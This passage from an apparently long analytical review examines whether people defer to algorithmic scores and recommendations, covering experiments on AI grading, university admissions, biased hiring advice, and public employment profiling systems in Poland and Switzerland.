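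The proposed explanation is that teachers defer to a strict AI because strictness makes it look competent. But the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, although the gap was smaller in the harsh one. Megalokonomou also told Dolan that the teachers rated the AI less competent, less fair and less accountable than a colleague.

This is hard to reconcile with the mediation analysis. The part of the effect that runs through ability is the product of two numbers:

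(the label's effect on the ability rating) × (the change in the gap for each extra point of ability rating)

The published product is positive, at 0.218 points. If the AI label lowered the ability rating, the first number is negative, so the second must be negative too. Teachers who thought more highly of the grader would then have left less of the error in place, which is the opposite of deferring to a competent machine. The explanation works only if the label raised the ability rating after the researchers adjusted for other differences between teachers, but the averages they describe suggest that the label lowered it.

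The teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work. This kept the questions from influencing the marks, but a teacher who had kept the 5 may have rated the AI's ability highly to justify keeping it. Goulas and colleagues describe the analysis as suggestive. The finding that the AI label mattered in the harsh case does not depend on this analysis, but why it mattered is still unknown.

Distrust did little to protect the teachers in the Greek study from the influence of AI scores. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a classroom pilot with 19 teachers, participants also distrusted the AI's scores, though they valued its feedback. The Greek results suggest that such teachers may still be influenced by a score they say they don't trust.

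### Other experiments with graders

Machine scores can also help graders. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a system for grading English essays by Chinese high-school students. Novice and expert graders marked more accurately and efficiently with the system's scores, confidence estimates and written explanations than without them. The benefit was greatest on essays the model scored with low confidence. This is some evidence that graders weren't simply copying the scores, because a model's low-confidence scores tend to be its least accurate.

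Xiao and colleagues' result is compatible with the Greek one, because graders can benefit on average from a tool that is usually right and still fail to correct it when it is wrong. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells likewise improved on average but did worse in some cases.

A number can lower marks even when it isn't a suggested mark. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers in China to evaluate the same course paper on online education. The paper came with a report from a fictitious AI-detection program, which put the share of AI-written content at either 7% or 87%. Teachers who saw 87% gave the paper lower marks overall and lower ratings for originality, language and logical structure.

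A teacher who believes that a machine wrote the paper may understandably rate its originality lower. But the logical structure was the same in every copy, and a detection rate has no bearing on it. Some reports also highlighted four formulaic but harmless sentences in red. The highlighting affected the ratings for language, and it changed how the detection rate influenced several measures, including the percentage mark.

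Every teacher in this experiment saw a report, so some of the difference may come from the 7% report reassuring teachers rather than the 87% report alarming them. The researchers used only one paper, and only 16 of the teachers had used such detection software before. They deliberately chose two extreme rates, so a report of 40% might have much less effect.

In other recent studies of AI in marking, the graders never saw an AI score, so the studies can't show whether graders defer to one. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), a semester-long experiment with 11 teaching assistants, the software showed its draft feedback only after the teaching assistant had finished grading. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, compared a language model's grades with those of teaching assistants who had worked independently. Such studies are more useful for identifying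 the kinds of error a reviewer would have to catch.

### What real marking adds

Real AI marks are often wrong in the same two directions as in the Greek experiment, too low for the best work and too high for the weakest. The University of Cambridge (2026) reports on a study in which AI systems marked psychology essays from three UK universities. The systems put an essay in the same broad grade band as the human examiners only 35% to 65% of the time. An essay that examiners had given 75 out of 100 scored several points lower on average with every system, and one they had given 50 scored several points higher.

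These errors are much smaller than 3 points out of 10, but they matter near a grade boundary. Suppose an essay deserves 71, the software gives it 66, and the examiner corrects half the error, roughly as the Greek teachers did. The final mark is 68.5, and the student gets a 2:1 instead of a first.

In other settings the errors are far larger. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven current models with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects marked out of 100. All seven models gave lower marks on average, from 6 points lower for Haiku 4.5 to 48 points lower for GPT-6 Sol. Some of this gap may come from the set-up, because the models had a slightly different rubric and no report of what happened when the students' code ran.

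A teacher with a whole stack of projects would soon notice that every mark was 40 points too low. The Greek teachers saw only one piece of work, so they had no such pattern to notice. Seeing many marks can therefore help a reviewer spot a constant error, which is also easy to fix if the ranking is sound. It helps less when strong work is marked a little too low and weak work a little too high, because the class average may look normal.

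An AI grader can agree closely with human graders overall and still give a student near a boundary a different grade. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI's total marks on handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97 with the human totals. But the exam was out of 20, and a difference of two marks was enough to change a student's grade. The researchers recommend that a person review every grade before it becomes official.

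Real work is also more ambiguous than a checklist with four ticks and a cross. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) tested AI graders on about 800 high-school students' answers to two biology questions. The AI graders agreed well with a human expert on very good and very bad answers but less well on middling ones. A second human expert's agreement with the first did not show this pattern. The AI graders' mistakes were therefore concentrated among partly correct answers, where a reviewer probably finds it hardest to decide the right mark. More training data from the same task reduced the problem but did not remove it.

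Mahinpei and colleagues found examples of such mistakes in the grading of 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem in a computer science course. On the last part, graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants chose the same grade for the quality of the solution 93% of the time, but the language model agreed with either group only 33% of the time. The model often found a real mistake but penalized it too severely. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip.

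A reviewer who checks the stated reason for such a mark will find that the student did make the mistake. To reject the mark, the reviewer must then judge how serious the mistake is, which is harder than noticing that four correct parts out of five can't add up to a 5.

*Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites Klein's 2003 finding that people who mark many tests without a break become inconsistent. A tired grader therefore has good reason to rely more on a tool. If fatigue raises the standard deviation of the grader's errors from 1.5 to 2.0 points in the earlier example, the best weight on the algorithm rises from 0.69 to 0.80. But a tired grader may also be worse at noticing the few marks that are badly wrong. Goulas and colleagues think ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could either increase reliance on the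 AI or make teachers judge more independently, but no experiment has yet varied these conditions with real marking.

### Admissions readers and a score chosen at random

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied real decisions at a highly selective American university. In the 2021–22 admissions cycle, readers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, produced by a model trained on past admissions decisions. A 10 meant that the applicant was in the top tenth of the pool by predicted chance of admission. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests, and it used the score to help busy readers decide where to direct their attention, not to admit or reject anyone automatically.

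Deliberately giving some applicants scores that were too low would have been unethical, so Lee and colleagues built two models in the same way, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, readers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

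Lee and colleagues call the resulting measure algorithmic sensitivity. For the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, it is

(admission rate when readers saw the higher score) − (admission rate when readers saw the lower score).

A value of zero means that, on average, it made no difference which score the readers saw. The two rates were about 4.4% and 4.0%, a difference of 0.42 percentage points with a standard error of 0.33, so the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

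The effect varied irregularly as the gap between the two scores widened, whereas it should have grown if readers had been following the scores. Going by the published admission rates, showing readers the higher score went with significantly better results for applicants when the first model's score was three steps higher and when the second model's was four steps higher. But applicants did significantly worse when the second model's score was five steps higher, and such reversals look like chance.

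The experiment rules out a large effect, but a smaller one could still matter to applicants. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only 4.0% of these applicants got in when readers saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.1 points would raise their chances by more than a quarter. The 3,561 applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model had better chances to begin with. Their admission rate differed by about half a percentage point depending on which score readers saw, but a group of this size leaves a margin of error of about two points either way.

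Researchers can measure algorithmic sensitivity without knowing who deserved a place, but for the same reason it can't show whether readers correct errors. Neither score was known to be wrong, and a reader who ignores all scores would have a sensitivity of zero without correcting anything. Lee and colleagues note that readers may have given the score little weight, or may have used it but ignored small differences, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

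The study also had no group of applications without a score. If both models undervalued the same kind of applicant and readers followed the scores, choosing between the models at random would not reveal this. The outcome was the final admissions decision, so the study missed any change in a reader's opinion too small to change that decision.

The admissions readers still look much less suggestible than the Greek teachers, which may be partly because they saw a different kind of number. The teachers saw a proposed mark on the same scale they had to use, in a survey that typically took seven minutes and had no consequences for a student. The readers saw a rough prediction beside a full application, including recommendation letters that the models had not used, and they were used to exercising their own judgement. Lee and colleagues did not vary any of these conditions, so they can't say which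 mattered. They warn that the result may not hold where scores are closely tied to decisions or where reviewers have less experience or discretion. A recruiter who sees a match score and has a "Reject" folder is closer to that situation than an admissions reader is.

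## Do recruiters copy a biased recommendation?

The best-known experiment on biased hiring advice is the basis for Wilson and Caliskan's argument about autonomy. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States to choose job candidates for interview, sometimes with recommendations that favoured one racial group. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and got usable answers from 528.

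Each participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three candidates. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, indicated each candidate's race. These four were all men, and a separate group of 40 people had rated them about equally qualified. The fifth had a CV for a different job and was there to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

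Only four candidates were suitable, so a participant who picked three of them had to leave one out. This forced everyone to favour one group by two to one, even participants who would have liked to interview all four.

Participants did this four times, first without advice and then in three rounds, in random order, where the screen showed which candidates an AI supposedly recommended. In one round, the AI recommended one white and one non-white candidate. In another, it had a moderate bias, which the researchers based on how three real language models ranked such CVs. For high-status jobs, such as sales engineer or nurse practitioner, about 74% of these recommendations favoured white candidates. For other participants, the direction of the bias was reversed. In the round with severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

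The researchers dropped rounds in which a participant picked the unqualified candidate and some others affected by a set-up error, leaving 1,526 rounds. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant picked more white than non-white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Balanced | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 0.75 | 0.70 |
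| Severe bias towards white candidates | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Balanced advice made no significant difference to participants' choices. Their choices were about as biased as the AI's recommendations when its bias was moderate, but significantly less biased than its recommendations when its bias was severe. The round without advice always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the change. But the balanced round was randomly ordered among the biased ones, and its results were close to those without advice, which makes that explanation less likely.

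### What the 90% means

*BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, cites this experiment as showing that people select the favoured candidates "up to 90% of the time". The experiment doesn't show that recruiters follow an AI's advice nine times out of ten.

The 90% is the share of choices that favoured white candidates when the AI was severely biased towards them and the job was high-status. Without advice the share was 49%, so the advice raised it by 41 percentage points. Someone who ignored the AI would still have agreed with it about half the time. If some participants always followed the AI and the rest chose as they would have without it, about 81% must have been followers. That is still a large majority, but it comes from the most extreme version of the advice.

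Participants had to pick three people and the AI recommended two, so at least one candidate it hadn't recommended always got through. When the AI was severely biased towards white candidates, about 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the equally qualified non-white candidates would have reached the interview. Without the AI's advice, about 75% of each group would have.

### Ties, and people who thought the advice was poor

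Most of the participants were not professional recruiters. When asked about their experience hiring and managing employees, 39% chose "a small amount", the most common answer. They received $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and their choices did not affect anyone's job. In an exploratory analysis, hiring experience did not predict their choices, but this is weak evidence about full-time recruiters because the sample probably included few of them.

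A more basic problem is that the candidates were equally good, so following the AI settled the choice without giving the imaginary employer a worse hire. Participants also had little reason to suspect the AI. A fair tool that picked two of the four suitable candidates at random would pick both white candidates one time in six, and two from the same group one time in three. Each participant saw severe bias only once, so it could easily have been a coincidence.

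The experiment is weak evidence of automation bias in the strict sense, because the CVs gave participants no reason to reject the recommended candidates. The AI never recommended a weak candidate over a strong one, so we don't know how many participants would have followed such a recommendation. But the non-white candidates lost interviews because of their race, whether the reviewer made a mistake or broke a tie.

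Participants who rated the recommendations as poor after the task had still shifted their choices towards them. When the AI was severely biased in favour of non-white candidates for high-status jobs, this group's probability of favouring white candidates was about 45 percentage points lower than without advice. This is hard to reconcile with the tie-break explanation, because people looking for a sensible way to break a tie would not normally choose advice they think is poor.

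Participants who called the recommendations unimportant followed them more selectively. Severe bias that matched common stereotypes, with white candidates recommended for high-status jobs and non-white candidates for low-status ones, changed their choices by only 4 points on average, while equally severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was easier to notice. They also cite a German experiment with biased pre-selection, in which people relied less on an AI when they noticed its bias.

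This makes it less likely that participants were only breaking ties, but the evidence isn't strong. The researchers looked at several characteristics and kept those that best fitted the data, so they treat these results as leads for further research. Participants also gave their ratings at the end, so some may have followed the advice before noticing that it was biased and rating it poorly. Even so, a reviewer's low opinion of a tool is a weak safeguard. The Greek teachers who distrusted AI grading also left much of its supposed error uncorrected.

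### Whether professionals behave alike

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't, to try to explain the difference. Five of the nine used workers from Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and gave them problems in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In three others, experts did a task from their own jobs, and the evidence of automation bias was much weaker. The four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on familiar tasks.

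This suggests that Wilson and colleagues' participants may have followed the AI more than recruiters would. But the survey compares only a few studies, which differed in many ways besides expertise, and its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found automation bias involved predicting the future from incomplete information, which is harder than checking a present fact. Recruiters make this kind of prediction. The Greek teachers were professionals marking work in their own subject, and Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good.

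Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters' real work on 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job. Since 2023, software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can check or skip before searching for themselves. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from the recruiters.

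Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio below 1 means women were selected at a lower rate than men.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI alone, if recruiters had contacted its top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
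| Recruiters who checked the recommendations, all contacts | 0.85 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from their own later searches | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI achieve more together than separately. This is doubtful because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry. The AI's own top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.70 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. The two sets of jobs therefore already differed by about 0.03 before recruiters chose anyone, which could account for most of the 0.04 difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

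A comparison within the same jobs avoids this problem. Where recruiters checked the list, the AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, while the people they contacted from that list had a ratio of 0.79. So the recruiters did not simply reproduce the AI's imbalance, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants largely did. But the recruiters' own searches for the same jobs were more balanced, at 0.88, so the list probably lowered the final ratio.

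It is less clear that the recruiters were correcting a bias. They could not see anyone's gender, and they may just have picked the candidates who best fitted the job. The AI's higher-ranked recommendations were already more balanced than its full list of 100. The ratio also uses everyone in the database as its baseline, including people with no qualifications for the job. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if every choice were fair.

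The Jobindex recruiters also had more freedom to depart from the AI's recommendations. They contacted an average of about 23 people per vacancy and could search for alternatives, while a participant with five CVs and four minutes could only choose whom to leave out.

### When the advice is fairer than the reviewer

If recommendations influence reviewers, a recommendation that is fairer than the reviewers should make their judgments fairer. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) tested this with 507 people in the American tech industry, 84% of whom had experience with hiring decisions. Each scored four real applicants for a web developer job, two men and two women, from 0 to 100. The researchers told them, truthfully, that their scores would help decide who was hired.

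All the evaluators saw the applicants' interview answers and a short profile. One group also saw first names, a second saw first names and an AI's score, and a third saw neither. Evaluators who saw names but no AI score gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6, a gap of 2.9 points. Without names there was almost no gap, so the evaluators were probably reacting to gender. With names and AI scores, the gap was 1.1 points and no longer statistically significant. The AI's own scores averaged 32 for women and 30 for men.

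Few evaluators copied the AI, and only 8% of their scores were within five points of its score. But it still influenced them heavily. Evaluators who saw the AI's scores gave an average of 56, compared with 73 for those who didn't. The AI's average was 31, so seeing its scores moved evaluators about 40% of the way towards it, a weight of advice of 0.4. This assumes that both groups would have given the same average score without the AI.

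The same weight roughly predicts what happened to the gender gap. If evaluators give the AI a weight of *w*, then

final gap = (1 − *w*) × evaluators' own gap + *w*  × AI's gap.

If evaluators give the AI's scores a weight of *w* = 0.4, combining their own gap of 2.9 points in favour of men with the AI's gap of 2 points in favour of women gives a predicted gap of 0.9 points in favour of men. The observed gap was 1.1 points. By the same formula, an AI that scored men 10 points higher would have widened the gap to 5.7 points. The advice therefore helps only if the AI's gap is smaller than the evaluators'.

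The evidence that the AI scores closed the gap is weaker than the main result suggests. When Avery and colleagues compared the two gaps directly, the difference was not significant for average scores (p = 0.22) or at the 50th or 75th percentile. It was significant at the 90th percentile (p = 0.02). The highest scores matter most for a shortlist, but one significant result out of four needs replication.

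The change was clearest among the roughly 40% of evaluators who believed that men are better at web development. They scored women 5.6 points lower than men when they didn't have the AI's scores and 0.6 points lower when they did. The researchers had not originally planned this analysis, but it fits the idea that a specific score can partly replace a stereotype. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a later field experiment in which human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not.

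Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, gave Mechanical Turk workers a task with a right answer. The workers read eight short biographies and had to find the four that belonged to a given occupation, such as attorney. The other four came from an occupation that is easily confused with it, such as paralegal. Both groups of four had equal numbers of men and women.

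Some workers received no advice, and others saw recommendations from one of three models. One model chose at random, one used a simple count of words and one was a neural network. The table shows the share of correct biographies found, averaged across the six occupations.

| Source of recommendations | Model alone | Worker with the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.58 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.57 |
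| Word count | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Neural network | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Random advice hardly affected the workers' accuracy, so they were not simply copying it. They could check the advice against the biographies, which often contradicted it when it was random. Wilson and colleagues' participants could not check recommendations this way because the CVs were equally good. This may explain much of the difference between the two experiments, and it suggests that recruiters are most open to influence when candidates are similarly qualified.

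The workers also discounted good advice too much. The neural network was slightly more accurate than the word count, but people did worse with the network in all six occupations. Peng and colleagues measured gender bias as the difference between the share of correct women that people found and the share of correct men. Some models reduced this difference and others increased it. Where people followed an accurate model less closely, they made more mistakes but their choices were less biased. So an employer can't tell from testing the model alone how biased the final decisions will be.

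### How biased real recommendations are

The harm from copying depends on how biased the recommendations are in practice. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. All the employers used software from pymetrics, which had applicants play online games and recommended them or not based on how they played.

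The researchers looked for adverse impact, which is a selection rate for one group that is substantially below that of the most-selected group. American regulators use the ratio

impact ratio = group's selection rate / most-selected group's selection rate

and treat a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Over all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Position by position, the results were worse. About 10.6% of the positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions attracted 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. Pooling the data hid this because the pattern varied between jobs.

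The first figure is a share of Black applicants' applications, but Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by some of the same researchers, gives it as 26% of Black applicants. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one such position. Adverse impact doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and the researchers had no independent measure of how well anyone would have done the job.

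These biases were milder than the ones in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. For Black applicants, the ratio across positions was 0.84. In the experiment, even the moderate bias gave non-white candidates about 26% of the recommendations and white candidates 74%, a ratio of roughly 0.36. Participants who received that advice chose candidates at a ratio of about 0.71, though the experiment's rules prevented a ratio below 0.5. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from its models and did not score CVs, so tools that rank CVs with a language model may well be more biased.

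Bommasani and colleagues don't know how hiring managers used the recommendations or whom the employers hired. They treat a "do not recommend" as a likely rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. If they are right, most applicants who got a "do not recommend" had no reviewer who could have copied or corrected it. A study they cite, of hiring with fewer applicants, found that people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

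A recruiter would also struggle to notice a bias of this size. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants for a job, a ratio of 0.75. By the researchers' statistical test, that difference becomes significant only with about 86 applicants from each group. The recruiter would need to see both the recommended and the rejected applicants and know everyone's race. About 60% of the applicants in these records had not reported theirs.

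## Do managers and advisers follow only the advice that suits them?

Reviewers may override a tool's recommendations more often for some candidates than for others. A reviewer with automation bias follows the tool too readily, whoever the candidate is. A reviewer who shows selective adherence follows advice that agrees with a prior belief or stereotype and ignores other advice, so the tool has the most influence when it confirms a prejudice. The table shows how each tendency would appear in a manager with a low opinion of one group.

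| | Candidate from the stereotyped group | Candidate from another group |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool favours the candidate** | Automation bias: manager follows the tool. Selective adherence: manager ignores it. | Both: manager follows the tool. |
| **Tool is against the candidate** | Both: manager follows the tool. | Automation bias: manager follows the tool. Selective adherence: manager ignores it. |

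Selective adherence can lead to discrimination even if the tool is unbiased. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 10% of the good candidates in every group. A manager corrects 60% of these mistakes for most candidates, but only 20% for candidates from a group he thinks poorly of. After his review, 8% of the good candidates in that group are still wrongly rejected, compared with 4% of the others, a difference that an audit of the tool alone would not detect.

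Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, suggest that people who would not discriminate openly may still discriminate passively by leaving a biased score unchanged.

Selective adherence is easy to confuse with plain prejudice. A manager who rejects 50% of one group and 30% of another without ever looking at the tool will agree with a larger share of the tool's rejections in the first group, even though the advice had no effect. To show selective adherence, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided without the advice. The American judges who treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score could have been following the scores selectively, or they could have been just as prejudiced without them.

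There is also some evidence against selective adherence. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, AI scores that slightly favoured women nearly closed the gender gap among evaluators who believed that men are better at the job. If these evaluators had ignored advice that contradicted their stereotype, the gap would have stayed about the same.

### Renewing teachers' contracts

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc proposed the idea of selective adherence and tested it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made decisions about renewing teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers, and the researchers varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

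The first experiment had 605 participants and tested only for automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of it, since participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. But this comparison can only show whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a person. It would miss participants who followed both kinds of advice against the evidence, although they would be making the mistake that automation bias refers to. Most of the error that the Greek teachers left in place, for example, was there under both labels.

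The second experiment, with 904 participants, again found no greater deference to the algorithm than to a human expert. The researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority (bottom row of the table). This effect was about as strong when the advice came from a human expert, so the experiment doesn't show that an algorithm gives people a better excuse for prejudice.

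The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who are more like the people who make such decisions. It confirmed the result on automation bias but found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this was because of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The experiment took place shortly afterwards, when civil servants may have been unusually alert to this kind of bias.

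That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Civil servants may also be less prone to selective adherence at any time, or more careful about how they appear in a survey. The earlier result could also have been due to chance. With one positive result and one failed replication, it is reasonable to suspect that reviewers adhere selectively, but this has not been established.

### A tool that marked Turkish applicants down

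Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested the idea in hiring, with 260 German-speaking participants. Nearly half were students, and most had no experience in personnel work. Each participant helped fill two jobs, a manager of AI projects and a software developer. For each job, they saw eight male applicants, each shown with a photo, a name, an age, a short career history and a score from 0 to 100 that supposedly came from an algorithm. They could change any score with a slider. The screen then showed two finalists, and participants said whether they were satisfied with the choice.

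Half of the participants saw fair scores. For the other half, the two applicants with Turkish names scored about 10 points lower than equally qualified German applicants and never became finalists. At the end, the researchers asked everyone whether the algorithm had been biased in favour of German applicants.

Of the 130 participants who saw the biased scores, 54 said yes, so about 60% missed the bias even when asked about it directly. The true share is probably higher, because 15 of the 130 who saw fair scores also said yes. If people who saw the biased scores were just as likely to say yes without noticing anything, only about a third of them noticed the bias.

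Participants corrected some of the bias anyway. In the published averages, participants who saw the biased scores raised the Turkish applicants by 1.9 points and lowered their German counterparts by 4.0, which narrowed the 10-point gap by nearly 6. But participants who saw fair scores also shifted them by 1.6 points in favour of the Turkish applicants. Only about 4 points of the correction were therefore a response to the bias, which left about 6 of the 10 points uncorrected. The Greek teachers left a similar share of a wrong mark in place.

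People who changed the scores more were no more likely to say that they had noticed the bias. A participant can see that an applicant deserves more than 80 and raise the score without connecting the error to the applicant's name. Participants who were dissatisfied with the finalists noticed the bias more often. For the manager job, 52% of them reported it, compared with 23% of those who were satisfied. Even so, of the 286 times participants rejected the finalists across both versions of the experiment, their main request was for more applicants from different backgrounds only 44 times. They asked for more experienced applicants 101 times.

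The evidence that participants used the scores selectively is much weaker. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach measured three attitudes towards Turkish people and compared each with how much participants changed the scores for each job. One of the six correlations was significant. Participants with more positive feelings towards Turkish people changed the manager scores more, but these feelings explained only about 2% of the variation. If attitudes made no difference and the six tests were independent, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one significant result.

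The measure also didn't suit the question. It added up changes in either direction across all eight applicants, so someone who moved the Turkish applicants further down would count as resisting the algorithm. The correlation appears to include all 260 participants, half of whom had no biased advice to follow or resist.

A similar problem affects the finding that prejudiced people overlooked the bias. Each extra point on a scale of negative feelings roughly doubled the odds that a participant reported no bias, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 3.1. But this analysis also covered both groups, so it combined people who missed a real bias with people who correctly said there was none. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach acknowledge that participants may also have said they noticed the bias to look unprejudiced. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people's prejudices determine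 which scores they correct, though it is good evidence that ordinary people correct a biased score only partly.

### Polish job centres, where staff rarely changed the result

Public employment services have used recommendations about people for longer than most employers have. In Poland, a scoring system introduced in 2014 sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. *Poland*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, describes how the system worked in almost 350 towns and cities. It used 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight of these, including age, gender and time out of work, came from registration. The other 16 came from an interview in which a clerk chose answers from lists on a screen.

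The consequences were serious, particularly for the about 30% of people in the third profile, who had major obstacles to work such as a chronic illness or an addiction. Job centres offered them little in practice, and according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, they were formally excluded from most employment programmes and nobody could appeal against their profile.

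The ministry had intended the system to advise clerks, who could accept or refuse each result. Early statistics showed that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results. AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason, but clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

The clerks followed the system even though they did not think highly of it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. People deferred to a tool they did not trust more clearly here than in the case of the Greek teachers, although the evaluation surveyed job centres, not individual clerks.

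Clerks changed fewer than 1% of results, which also limits how much selective adherence could have mattered. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile. Clerks could have widened this disparity by correcting other people's profiles more often, but most of it must have come from the scoring.

However, a clerk could influence the result without overriding it. People could describe their main obstacle to finding work in their own words, but the clerk had to match the answer to one of 22 options. A clerk who knew how the scoring worked could choose the option that led to the desired profile and would still be recorded as agreeing with the computer. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to what the unemployed person expected, though it doesn't say how often or by what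 means. The override rate would not include any selective choice of options, whether made out of kindness or prejudice.

The Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because parliament had not set out in law what data the system could use. The government then decided to abolish it.

The Austrian employment service's algorithm also sorts job seekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work. The agency calls it a "second opinion", which is weak evidence that staff would review its classifications independently, since the Polish system was advisory too.

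### Swiss caseworkers, who ignored the predictions

Caseworkers in Switzerland did almost the opposite. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a 2005 trial in which software predicted how each programme would affect a job seeker's chances. For one person, it predicted 6.7 months of stable employment over the next year with no programme for now, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a course in job search. It also marked which options were statistically the best. The researchers randomly chose which of 283 caseworkers could see these predictions on a website. All the caseworkers remained free to choose any programme.

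Caseworkers with access opened the predictions for only 37% of their job seekers, and 15% of the caseworkers never opened any. Their decisions matched the top prediction for 12% of job seekers. The rate was also 12% in the other group, for whose job seekers the researchers calculated predictions but showed them to no one. Counting any of the statistically best options as a match raised the figure to 29% in both groups. These results exclude Geneva, where caseworkers hardly used the website.

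In the trial, caseworkers with access to the software chose the top option for 20% of job seekers in Basel and 8% in Zürich. Among caseworkers without access, the figures were 22% and 7%, so the difference between the cities did not come from Basel's caseworkers trusting the software more.

Perhaps the caseworkers who did look at a prediction followed it. A direct comparison would be misleading because they chose when to look, so Behncke and colleagues used the random assignment instead. If a prediction that nobody opens has no effect, then

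effect of looking = (match rate with access − match rate without access) / share of job seekers whose predictions caseworkers opened.

With a share of 37%, a difference of 1 percentage point between the groups would mean an effect of 2.7 points where caseworkers looked. For all regions combined, the estimated effect on choosing the top option was between 0 and −3 points and not statistically significant. Estimates for single regions ranged from +3 to −15 points. Only the lowest, for newly registered job seekers in Basel, was significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for differences between job seekers. Looking at a prediction apparently did not make caseworkers more likely to follow it.

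Behncke and colleagues rule out the possibility that the caseworkers were already making the recommended choices, and think they either had too much confidence in their own judgement or saw the software as a threat to their freedom to decide. Staff in Canada also resisted a support system, because they feared losing their jobs to it. The ministry never put the system into use, partly because of this resistance, and deleted its database in 2002.

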